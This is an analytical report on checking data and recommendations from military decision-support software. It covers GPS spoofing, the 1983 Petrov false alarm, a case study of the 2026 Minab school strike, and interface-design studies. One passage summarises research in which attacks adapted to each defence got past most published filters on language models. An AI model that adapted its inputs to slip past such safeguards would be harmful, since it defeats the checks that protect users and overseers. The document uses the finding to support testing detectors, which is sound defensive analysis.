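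A valid signature is good evidence that whoever held the key signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since, but it isn't evidence that the content is true. NSA makes the same point and compares the record to a nutrition label, which tells buyers what is in the food and leaves the decision to them. A camera will put a valid signature on a photo of a wooden decoy rocket launcher. A ship that signed all its position reports would still broadcast false ones if its GPS receiver accepted a spoofed signal. An enemy who steals the key can sign anything. An old file also keeps its valid signature, so its age still needs to be checked.

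NSA also warns against treating media without provenance as less trustworthy, because people may omit provenance for privacy or technical reasons. That makes sense for a civilian's phone video, which should count as unverified rather than false, but less so for pictures from a unit's own drones. If every drone is supposed to sign its pictures and a picture arrives unsigned, somebody should find out why before using it.

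Provenance is also useful after a deception is discovered. If the unit knows which recommendations used the false feed, it can withdraw those and keep the rest, which helps stop distrust from spreading to unaffected tools.

### Independent sources and the 1983 false alarm

The third check is whether the sources are independent. The reviewer should ask what single failure could make them all wrong. Two radars of the same design may share a software fault, and two intelligence reports may quote the same informant. In the invented air-defence case, a match between the transponder reply and the airline timetable doesn't show that the reply is genuine, because an enemy who has read the timetable can send a matching reply.

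The same problem affects reporting on the Gulf. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites an assessment in Wired as reaching a similar figure of about 1,100 affected ships. Windward had also published that number. Unless Wired's figure rests on different data, the agreement is not additional evidence for the number.

The case of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov shows how hard it can be to confirm a warning independently in time. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), based on an interview with him, reports that he called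 it a false alarm less than five minutes after the alert began.

According to Chatham House, the London think tank, Petrov looked for confirmation by checking other satellites in the same network, and their readings matched the alarm. The console also gave the warning the highest level of reliability, which made him more suspicious because the system supposedly couldn't reach that level in such conditions. Bad weather ruled out a visual check. The matching readings were weak confirmation, since satellites of the same type could share the same weakness. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites took turns watching the American missile fields and one was on duty that night, so it is unclear how much the others could have added.

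A source's silence is evidence against an attack only if the source would have reported one by then. Accounts of the incident often mention that Soviet ground radar showed nothing, and both Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* and The Washington Post list this among Petrov's reasons. But the radars couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon, so they would have picked up an attack only some minutes after the satellites did. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at up to 15 minutes from radar and perhaps 30 from satellites, which suggests a gap of around 15 minutes. Petrov decided in under five, when the radar screen would have been blank even in a real attack, so the blank screen was almost no evidence that the alarm was false.

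Petrov's decision therefore depended mostly on other things. He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew that the system had gone into service too early and had flaws. Chatham House reports that he later put the odds at 50/50. He was right, but his reasoning about the number of missiles would have failed if American strategy had been to begin with a small strike.

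The probable cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculate that the sun, the missile fields and the satellite had lined up so that high clouds could reflect bright sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches, so all five reports came from the same error.

Soviet engineers apparently responded by adding an independent view of the missile fields. From the following year, according to the same analysis, a satellite in a different orbit also watched the fields from a very different angle. Sunlight could blind either satellite, but not both at once. When choosing a second source, it helps to ask whether whatever fools the first would also fool the second. Sources with different manufacturers or owners can still be fooled by the same thing.

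An American false alarm in 1979 shows independent confirmation working as planned. Someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at the US warning centre in Colorado, and it simulated every sign of a massive Soviet attack. Forden and colleagues report that American leaders discovered the mistake by checking the raw data from the early-warning satellites, which showed no launches. Those data did not come from the tape, so the tape could not corrupt them. It also helped that this check was standard procedure, so nobody had to think of it while missiles were apparently on the way.

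A decision-support system needs a similar route to the raw data, so that a reviewer can look at the radar return or the original photograph without the software's label. If reviewers can see the data only through the fused picture, every check depends on the fusion software.

### Plausibility and contrary evidence

A reviewer can also test data against physics, even without a second source. The simplest test is to divide the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. If a cargo ship appears 30 kilometres from where it was ten minutes ago, it would have had to travel at 180 kilometres an hour, which no cargo ship can do. Software can run this test on every record.

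RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) summarises a Georgia Institute of Technology study of AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. The researchers found 31 areas with persistently abnormal GPS activity. In one of these areas, in the Red Sea, they detected it months before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025. At least 22 of the areas showed strong evidence of spoofing that can make ships report impossible movements. The evidence in the other areas was presumably weaker, even though the researchers had a global data set and plenty of time.

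Failing a plausibility test is strong evidence that something is wrong, but passing only rules out crude errors. A careful enemy will avoid impossible speeds. The straight lines towards Hormuz looked odd to analysts who knew how ships normally sail there, but a ship can physically sail in a straight line.

The last check is a search for contrary evidence, and it usually takes longest. Reviewers do it best if they decide beforehand what they would expect to see if the recommendation were wrong. If the contact marked hostile is an airliner, it should answer a radio call, and air traffic control should know about it. The same check applies to the 1995 rocket. A single Trident could have been the start of an attack, meant to blind Russian radars, but a larger wave of missiles should then have followed soon. Western analysts believe that Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields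 at the time and detected no launches.

The reviewer rarely has time to check everything, so they should skip any check that couldn't change the decision. If the crew would hold fire whatever a second radar showed, looking at it wastes seconds. A radio call that would settle whether to fire should come before checks that would only add detail.

These checks also need working alternatives to the suspect data. In Hormuz, according to Scientific American, crews could fall back on binoculars, the shape of the shoreline and radar that doesn't use GPS. Crews that practise only with good data may forget how to use such alternatives. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that on 1 October 2026 the UK's coastguard agency advised sailors to practise fixing their position by radar, by sight and by the stars. It also cites Windward's count of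 124,235 vessels affected by GPS interference in the third quarter of the year, up nearly 12 per cent on the second.

### Automated detectors

People can't run five checks on each of 10,000 records a day, so software has to do some of the checking. Some receivers check for signs of spoofing, some programs flag records that don't fit the usual pattern, and others are designed to recognise AI-generated images. Civilian ships are starting to use such tools. On 20 October 2026 the Japanese ship classification society ClassNK extended its safety guidelines to cover ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew.

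False alarms are a problem even for an accurate detector. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of false records and only 1 per cent of true ones. If 10 of the day's 10,000 records are false, it will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 100 true ones. Fewer than one flag in ten will be correct, and one reviewer spending nine minutes on each would need more than 16 hours to check them all. A crew that learns that most flags are wrong will start to ignore them.

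Then the enemy begins a spoofing campaign, and 1,000 of the 10,000 records are false. The same detector now flags 950 of those and 90 genuine ones, so 91 per cent of its flags are right. A crew that learned to ignore its flags in quiet weeks would be wrong to keep ignoring them. A sudden rise in the number of flags is often better evidence of an attack than any single flag.

Detectors also tend to do worse on new fakes than on the ones their designers used for testing. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fake video, audio and images that had circulated in 2024 and tested detectors on them. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. A buyer can learn little from a supplier's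 accuracy figure without knowing how recent the test material was.

Detection is harder when the opponent studies the detector. The NSA calls detecting manipulated media a "cat and mouse game", and research on language models supports this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against malicious inputs, including filters meant to detect them. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the original tests had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but they had mostly used fixed attacks that took no account of the defence. An enemy who obtains the detector, or can see how it responds, can adapt attacks to it in the same way.

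This changes what a clean result means, even though the screen shows the same green tick. Suppose one record in ten is false. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the false records, a record that passes has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being false. If the enemy has adapted and the detector catches only 20 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent, hardly better than the 10 per cent before the test.

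A unit can limit the damage by testing the detector with probe cases, as it tests the crew. Some of these cases should come from a team that has access to the detector and tries to beat it. The unit should also keep looking for an independent source when the detector shows a green tick, particularly when the record supports a strike. The detector shouldn't rely on the feed it is supposed to judge. For example, a spoofing alarm that compares a ship's GPS position with the AIS positions of its neighbours may not go off if one false signal has shifted all the positions together.

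## The Minab school strike as a failure of checking

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still classified it as military. Nobody appears to have reported any Iranian deception, and a test for spoofing or forgery would not have flagged the records, because they were genuine but out of date.

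### How a school stayed in the database

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the school building lay inside the IRGC compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The base remained in use less than 100 yards away. UN investigators, quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, found that the school had operated since 2016 and had murals, signs and playgrounds visible in public sources. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field.

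The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that in 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database. The military classification stayed in place for almost seven more years. It isn't clear how strong a warning the analyst left, which matters because a note about a new wall is much easier to ignore than a note that the site is a school. The Decoder's headline says the note identified the site as a school, whereas The New Indian Express and The Free Press Journal mention only changes to the site. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which Senator Kaine's office (2026) published in July, falls between these accounts and describes concerns about whether the military classification was accurate.

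The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. But pictures from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field, since the commercial image from 2018 did. The pictures may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising them. A rule requiring recent images would help if the pictures were too old, but it would do little if they showed the football field and nobody looked closely.

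### From the target list to the strike

American planners had lists of Iranian targets before the war. According to the letter from Senator Kaine's office, the school was among the "verified targets" and the outdated information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff then had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

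Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and prioritize targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the Pentagon's review as saying that preparing a list of proposed targets took staff hours in earlier conflicts, but that much of this work took minutes with Maven. The work included checking whether each target served the aims of the operation. If the database entry is wrong, a school can pass that check.

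The Minab site then went through further reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets and match weapons to them), lawyers and commanders. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Common-source error can affect reviewers as well as sensors. If everyone works from the same wrong record and nobody looks at the site afresh, the last reviewer is little more likely to notice the mistake than the first. By contrast, if each of the five groups independently caught half of such errors, only about three in 100 would get past them all.

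Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm mitigation team reviewed the site. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one.

Warnings about the age of the intelligence apparently reached senior officials. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that CNN's sources described messages telling these officials that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. A later CNN article, carried by KEYT, says the warnings came from critical databases and cites two sources who said that commanders ignored them for "expediency".

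Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present when three missiles hit the compound, while Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

Counts of the dead differ, though the more detailed ones are close. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 156, based on reporting by Drop Site News. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths across the Minab strike and a second one in Lamerd. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* attributes 22 of those deaths to Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab.

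There is no final official count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168, Just Security gives at least 165, and the summary at the top of KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives 182. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes the group's own record of victims' names and ages. Evidence of this kind could eventually settle the number.

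### What is established and what rests on unnamed officials

There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible. In May, according to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. The evidence for the physical changes to the site is also strong, because outsiders can examine the satellite images.

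The account of what happened inside the American system is much less well supported. The analyst's note, the high confidence at each review, the missing civilian-harm check and the reliance on Maven all come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. Many outlets, including Zee News, The Free Press Journal and The New Indian Express, have repeated these claims, but they were retelling Bloomberg's article, so the repetition adds no evidence.

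The explanation that the intelligence was outdated has somewhat better support. CNN and the New York Times each reported it from their own sources, and a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in March attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. But the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its report, which officials say has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that top officials intended to hold it until after the US elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

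The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and that American forces had acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. The mission drew on 73 interviews, satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice. Shalev reports that it wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, so its conclusions about what American commanders knew are presumably inferred from outside evidence. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

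According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If planners chose the building for that reason, the old classification was only one of two errors. Correcting the database would have helped, but somebody would also have needed to question the report about the commander.

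### Whether staff relied too much on Maven

According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence or contradictions in the data behind a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame for the strike. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but added that users can come to expect software to do things the contract doesn't promise.

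Palantir's denial may be correct, but the expectation could still have done harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target records are out of date and that a working age check would flag 45 of them. Staff who believe the software runs this check will assume that only about five out-of-date records remain unflagged. If it runs no such check, all 50 remain unflagged. The absence of flags ought to be a clue, but a reviewer who handles 20 of the targets would expect only about one flag and could easily see none without becoming suspicious.

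This would be an error of omission caused by automation bias, but there is little evidence that it happened. The published accounts don't establish how many people had this expectation, whether any of them handled the Minab file, or what they would have checked if they had known that Maven wouldn't do it for them. A supervisor could have discovered the expectation beforehand by asking each reviewer who was responsible for checking the age of the data. If the imagery specialists had named Maven and Palantir had named the government, the supervisor would have seen that each was leaving the check to someone else.

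CNN's reporting suggests almost the opposite failure. If databases had already flagged the intelligence as old, commanders had the alert that some of their staff expected from Maven, and they overrode it. Too much faith in software doesn't explain that decision. Both failures may have happened, with senior officers dismissing a general warning about the list while reviewers below them assumed their screens would show any problem with a particular target. In that case, another alert would have helped only if someone had to resolve it before the target could move forward.

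In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake was more likely. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its sources. These statements don't necessarily conflict with Bloomberg's later account. The original error was human, since people entered the wrong classification and failed to correct it. That doesn't settle whether other people then checked less carefully because they had Maven.

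According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a more limited role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. Neither account establishes that Claude proposed the school, which may have come from the prewar lists.

Cooper has said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information quickly while people made the final decision about what to strike and when. No published evidence contradicts this. But the Minab strike shows the weakness of human approval as a safeguard, because the people who approved it apparently believed the database. They had the authority to stop the strike but, as far as anyone has reported, they had no new information that would have given them a reason to.

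### Which check would have caught the error

The times below are rough assumptions for a single site, and none comes from the investigation.

| Check | Time | Likely result at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Read the date of the last observation | Seconds | Shows that the record is old, but not that the site is a school |
| Search other intelligence systems for notes | Minutes, if someone has linked them | Finds the analyst's 2019 remarks |
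| Look at a recent satellite image | 10 minutes | Shows separate entrances, a playground and a football field |
| Search public maps and websites | 10 minutes | Probably finds the school |
| Full civilian-harm review | An hour or more | Finds the school, unless the team uses the same old record |
| Watch the site before attacking | Hours | Shows children arriving, on a school day |

Looking at a recent satellite image seems the most useful check for the time it takes. It doesn't depend on the database, and the signs of a school were large and in the open. At ten minutes each, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or about 17 hours for each of ten analysts. That's a lot of work in the last days before a war, but the school had been there for about ten years, so analysts could have checked the older entries in peacetime and then looked again only at sites that had changed.

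Reading the date would have taken even less effort, but it only helps if an old date triggers another check. CNN's account suggests that senior officials already knew the intelligence was old. A rule could have made that check automatic, for example by keeping any building off the strike list until someone had looked at an image less than six months old. Commanders could still waive the rule in an emergency, but they would have to name the target and sign the waiver themselves.

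Linking the two intelligence systems would have taken longer to set up, but then added almost no work per target. It would have helped only if the analyst's note was clear and someone read it. If the link delivered every old remark about every site, the important ones could be buried, so a note that disputes a target's classification should probably block any strike on that target until someone answers the note.

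The cuts to the civilian-harm team mattered partly because they left less time to check each target. If the team had four 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, one person would have less than three minutes for each, while ten people would have nearly half an hour. Ten people could have looked at recent pictures of every site, but one person would have had to choose a few targets for closer review and might not have picked a school that the database listed as a naval facility. The team's sources of information matter more than its size, though, because even ten people could have gone wrong if they had relied on the same database to decide what was civilian.

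Watching the site would have been the most reliable check, but it would also have taken by far the most resources. No air force can watch 1,000 places for hours before a surprise attack, though it could watch a few where the other evidence is weak. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody had verified what was happening on the ground or asked whether civilians were there. Bryant was outside the investigation, but what officials later told Bloomberg is broadly consistent with his account.

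### Whether people would have caught it without AI

A slower staff using the same database could easily have made the same mistake. Analysts had years to correct the wrong classification but did not. Removing Maven would not have linked the two systems, replaced the old pictures or restored the civilian-harm team.

The stronger argument against the software is that it sped up the campaign. If lists had still taken hours to prepare, commanders might have approved fewer targets for the first day, and the school might not have been among them. Or they might have demanded the same 1,000 targets and given the reviewers even less time. Maven saved staff a good deal of time, which they could have spent looking at recent images. According to the available accounts, commanders chose instead to strike more targets sooner, which the software made possible.

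A single strike can't show whether Maven makes targeting errors more or less common. More than 1,000 other targets went through the process, and if someone using Maven spotted a hospital on the list and removed it, the press probably never reported it. To compare the old process with the new one, investigators would need the error rate for each, including mistakes that reviewers caught in time. If the unnamed officials have described the reviews accurately, the strike does establish that a wrong record can pass through several human reviews and still kill people.

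After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but hard to judge without knowing how many bad records it missed or how many good ones it flagged. A function that searches only the main targeting database would not have found the 2019 note.

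The Pentagon could test the function on the February target list, using only the data available then. The test should measure how many bad records the function catches besides the school's, and how long reviewers need to sort through the false alarms. Staff should see the results before using the function in another campaign, because some of them reportedly already believed Maven did this job.

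## Showing users when to doubt a recommendation

If Maven didn't check the age of the data behind a target, any Central Command staff who thought it did could have learned otherwise from a line on the screen reading "age of data: not checked."

A screen can also show users how much to trust a recommendation, make them think before they accept it, or withhold advice that is probably wrong. Each approach slows decisions or makes them less accurate, which matters most when people are in a hurry.

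### Confidence that matches results

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80 per cent of recommendations marked "80%" should be correct. Once someone has established which past recommendations were correct, a supervisor can test calibration by grouping them by confidence figure and calculating the share that were correct in each group.

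Numbers convey uncertainty better than words. The researcher Barbara Mellers and her team asked exceptionally good forecasters how they interpreted the standard terms for uncertainty. According to a National Academies account, the forecasters' probability ranges were on average about twice as wide as the official ones. Mellers added that nobody can score such terms for accuracy, so analysts who use them can hardly learn from their mistakes.

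A confidence figure may be calibrated and still not help users decide which recommendations to check. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If it shows 90 per cent beside every one, the figure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. A better system might show 98 per cent beside 800 of them and 58 per cent beside the other 200. If those figures are calibrated too, 84 of the 100 errors are among the 200, so a crew with time for only 200 checks knows which recommendations to check.

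Suppose an enemy plants false records in the data used for 80 of the 800 high-confidence recommendations, and the system gets all 80 wrong. It still shows 98 per cent, because it calculates that figure on the assumption that the data are genuine.

| Confidence on the screen | Recommendations | Errors with genuine data | Errors with 80 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 16 | 94 |
| 58% | 200 | 84 | 84 |

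Only 88 per cent of the high-confidence recommendations are now right. If the crew checks only the other 200, which saves time on a normal day, it will look at fewer than half of the errors and none of the planted ones, because those are all displayed as high-confidence.

### A separate indicator for the data

The system could lower its confidence figure when the data may be false, but the operator couldn't tell from the figure alone why it was low. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the data are genuine, and the label is always wrong when they aren't, the chance that a 98 per cent label is right is 0.8 × 0.98, or 78 per cent. A blurred photograph of a real aircraft could also produce 78 per cent. The operator should respond to the blurred photograph by looking more closely or getting a better picture from the same camera, but should check suspect data against a source that doesn't depend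 on them.

The 80 per cent would also be mostly guesswork. A supervisor can calibrate a model's confidence on thousands of past cases, but few units know of enough deceptions to calibrate an estimate of how likely the data is to be false. The screen should therefore show the model's confidence as a percentage and describe the state of the data with facts the crew can check.

| Data indicator | What must have happened |
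|---|---|
| Confirmed | A source that doesn't share the feed agrees |
| Not checked | Nobody has compared the data with an independent source |
| In conflict | Two sources disagree, and the screen names both |
| Suspect | A feed has failed, is out of date or shows signs of interference |

"Not checked" must look different from "confirmed", or users will take the absence of a warning to mean the data is sound. Automated detection of bad data can turn the indicator to "suspect", but if it finds nothing, the indicator should stay at "not checked", since a skilled enemy may get past the detector. Reading the indicator takes a second or two. The advice to separate it from the model's confidence is based on this reasoning rather than on an experiment, so a unit that adopts it should test whether its crews respond to the indicator.

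### More detail about uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether a more detailed display of uncertainty helps people more than a single confidence score. It split 192 people into four equal groups, and each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw uncertain words marked in colour. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

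| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No clear change | No clear change | 64.8% |

None of the displays clearly improved accuracy or changed how long people took. Marking words made people agree with the AI more. Scoring each step made them check less outside the system, but also made them less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have felt able to judge the answer from the scores alone.

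The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each display also used a different calculation and kind of picture. The colours, for instance, showed the probability the model assigned to each word, not whether the sentence was true. The researchers also warn that such scores are often too high, even when the answer is wrong.

The drop in outside checks is the most worrying result for military use. A detailed diagram of the software's reasoning may look like a thorough check, but it contains no independent evidence if every step relies on the same transponder feed. An operator with a minute to spare would do better to make a radio call than to study the diagram. Designers can encourage this by putting the button for the independent check next to the confidence figure.

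### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Software can also explain why it made a recommendation. Jeff Druce, a scientist at the contractor Charles River Analytics, argues in JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025) that people won't trust a machine's plan unless they can see the reasoning behind it. Druce's team built AI agents that did well in some situations and badly in others. Users who got explanations understood the agents better, deployed them more appropriately and trusted them more. Druce calls the results statistically significant but gives no effect sizes, and he works on the explanation software himself.

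A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

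Explanations made no clear difference to accuracy, but participants followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Later analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This happened even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which is better feedback than most military users get.

The explanations also added time that the published response times leave out, because the text appeared word by word and timing started only when it was complete. At the average delay of about 0.06 seconds per word, an 80-word explanation would have taken about five seconds to appear. People who saw the most extreme version also took longer to answer once the text was complete.

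The two results may differ because the explanations gave people different kinds of information. Druce's users learned when an agent tended to fail, which is useful for every later decision. Marusich and colleagues gave people an argument for one answer, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer too. If so, operators should learn the system's general weaknesses before their shift, and the screen should have little space for arguments supporting the label.

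An explanation is most useful if the user can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. An operator can't check "Hostile, because its flight profile matches known attack patterns" in a minute, but can check "Hostile, because it is 40 kilometres outside the airline route" at a glance if the map shows the route. Extra detail also closed the gap between software and human sources in the Israeli experiments, though not necessarily by improving decisions.

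### Making people think before they accept

A screen can make the user stop and reason without adding information, using features that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these come from fields like medicine and aviation, and include checklists and a requirement to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. Military software could hide its label for a contact until the operator has recorded an answer, require the operator to give a reason before accepting the label, or prompt them to consider what else the contact might be.

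The best figures on having users decide before they see the AI's advice come from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). In its second experiment, 316 people played doctors who used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, and a poorer or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Some worked against a timer.

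| | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case, no timer | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time per case, with timer | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Poor or wrong advice followed, no timer | 41% | 36% |
| Poor or wrong advice followed, with timer | 59% | 44% |
| Average score with timer (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

With the timer running, deciding first added 14 seconds per case and substantially reduced the share of bad advice that people followed. The overall scores didn't differ clearly, so the gain must have been small or offset by other mistakes. Deciding first could still be worthwhile for an air-defence crew, since following a false "hostile" label could lead them to shoot down an airliner.

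Even in a slower job, where the reviewer gets six recommendations an hour and takes nine minutes to check each, adding 14 seconds to every check raises the average wait from 81 minutes to 111.

A supervisor could limit the drawbacks of deciding first by requiring it only of the people it helps. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who followed the most bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard cases under time pressure, deciding first raised these participants' score from 55 to 70 per cent but gave the others no clear gain. Probe cases could identify the people in a real crew who follow the most bad advice. People may also need help after the time pressure ends, because in the researchers' other experiment, with 159 people, participants who had worked against a timer kept working quickly once it was gone.

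In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues also had every cadet answer before seeing the advice. The low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice may therefore not carry over to a console that shows the label immediately.

Evidence is mixed on prompts that ask people to challenge the advice. A dissertation on military cyber intelligence tested three aids against a control condition, with 156 participants who handled intercepted signals, imagery or public sources. One aid asked questions that challenged the AI's conclusion, another made participants think up alternative scenarios, and the third helped them reason about probabilities. The challenging questions worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control condition, and they helped more when the evidence was ambiguous.

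That is a very large effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant given the questions would outscore about 90 per cent of those not given them. With only around 39 people per condition, the true gain could easily be smaller. The questions may also have made participants more suspicious of the AI in general, which would help in an experiment where the AI is often wrong but do harm in service if the AI is usually right.

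*AI Watchdog* describes a bigger test of similar prompts, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The three forcing prompts didn't reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Challenging questions are therefore worth trying for a planning staff with time to answer them, but a commander shouldn't count on a gain of 13 points.

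Prompts also lose their value if people answer them mechanically. An operator who has to type a reason 200 times a day will soon reuse the same one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found most frustrating or cumbersome. Hurried people may also give up a good first answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which 28 participants moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

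One simple addition is a "cannot identify" button that the operator can press before the AI's label appears. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. The button records the operator's doubt before the label can suppress it. If the operator then moves from "cannot identify" to "hostile" without opening another source, anyone reviewing the log can see that the label alone changed their mind.

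### Withholding or flagging advice

A second program could also predict when a recommendation is likely to be wrong, then hide it or add a warning. This adds no time when the advice is good. But hiding advice helps only if the user would do better alone on that case. In the alien task, participants who worked against the timer without AI scored only 0.51 and took 44 seconds per case.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which 1,096 people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. In one version, people saw an algorithm's estimate only when a second model predicted that it would help. Noti and Chen found that this selective advice improved decisions. But Henrique and Santos's totals from the same data work out to 57.5 points per decision with selective advice and 57.8 when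 people always saw the advice after giving a first answer. The advantage of selective advice may depend on the scoring rule or on the alternative, so a buyer should ask what a supplier compared it with.

Henrique and Santos propose a different way to judge when advice deserves trust, based on a puzzle about a gambler choosing between slot machines, or bandits, with unknown payouts. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each choice. Here the possible answers, such as "hostile" and "airliner", take the place of the slot machines.

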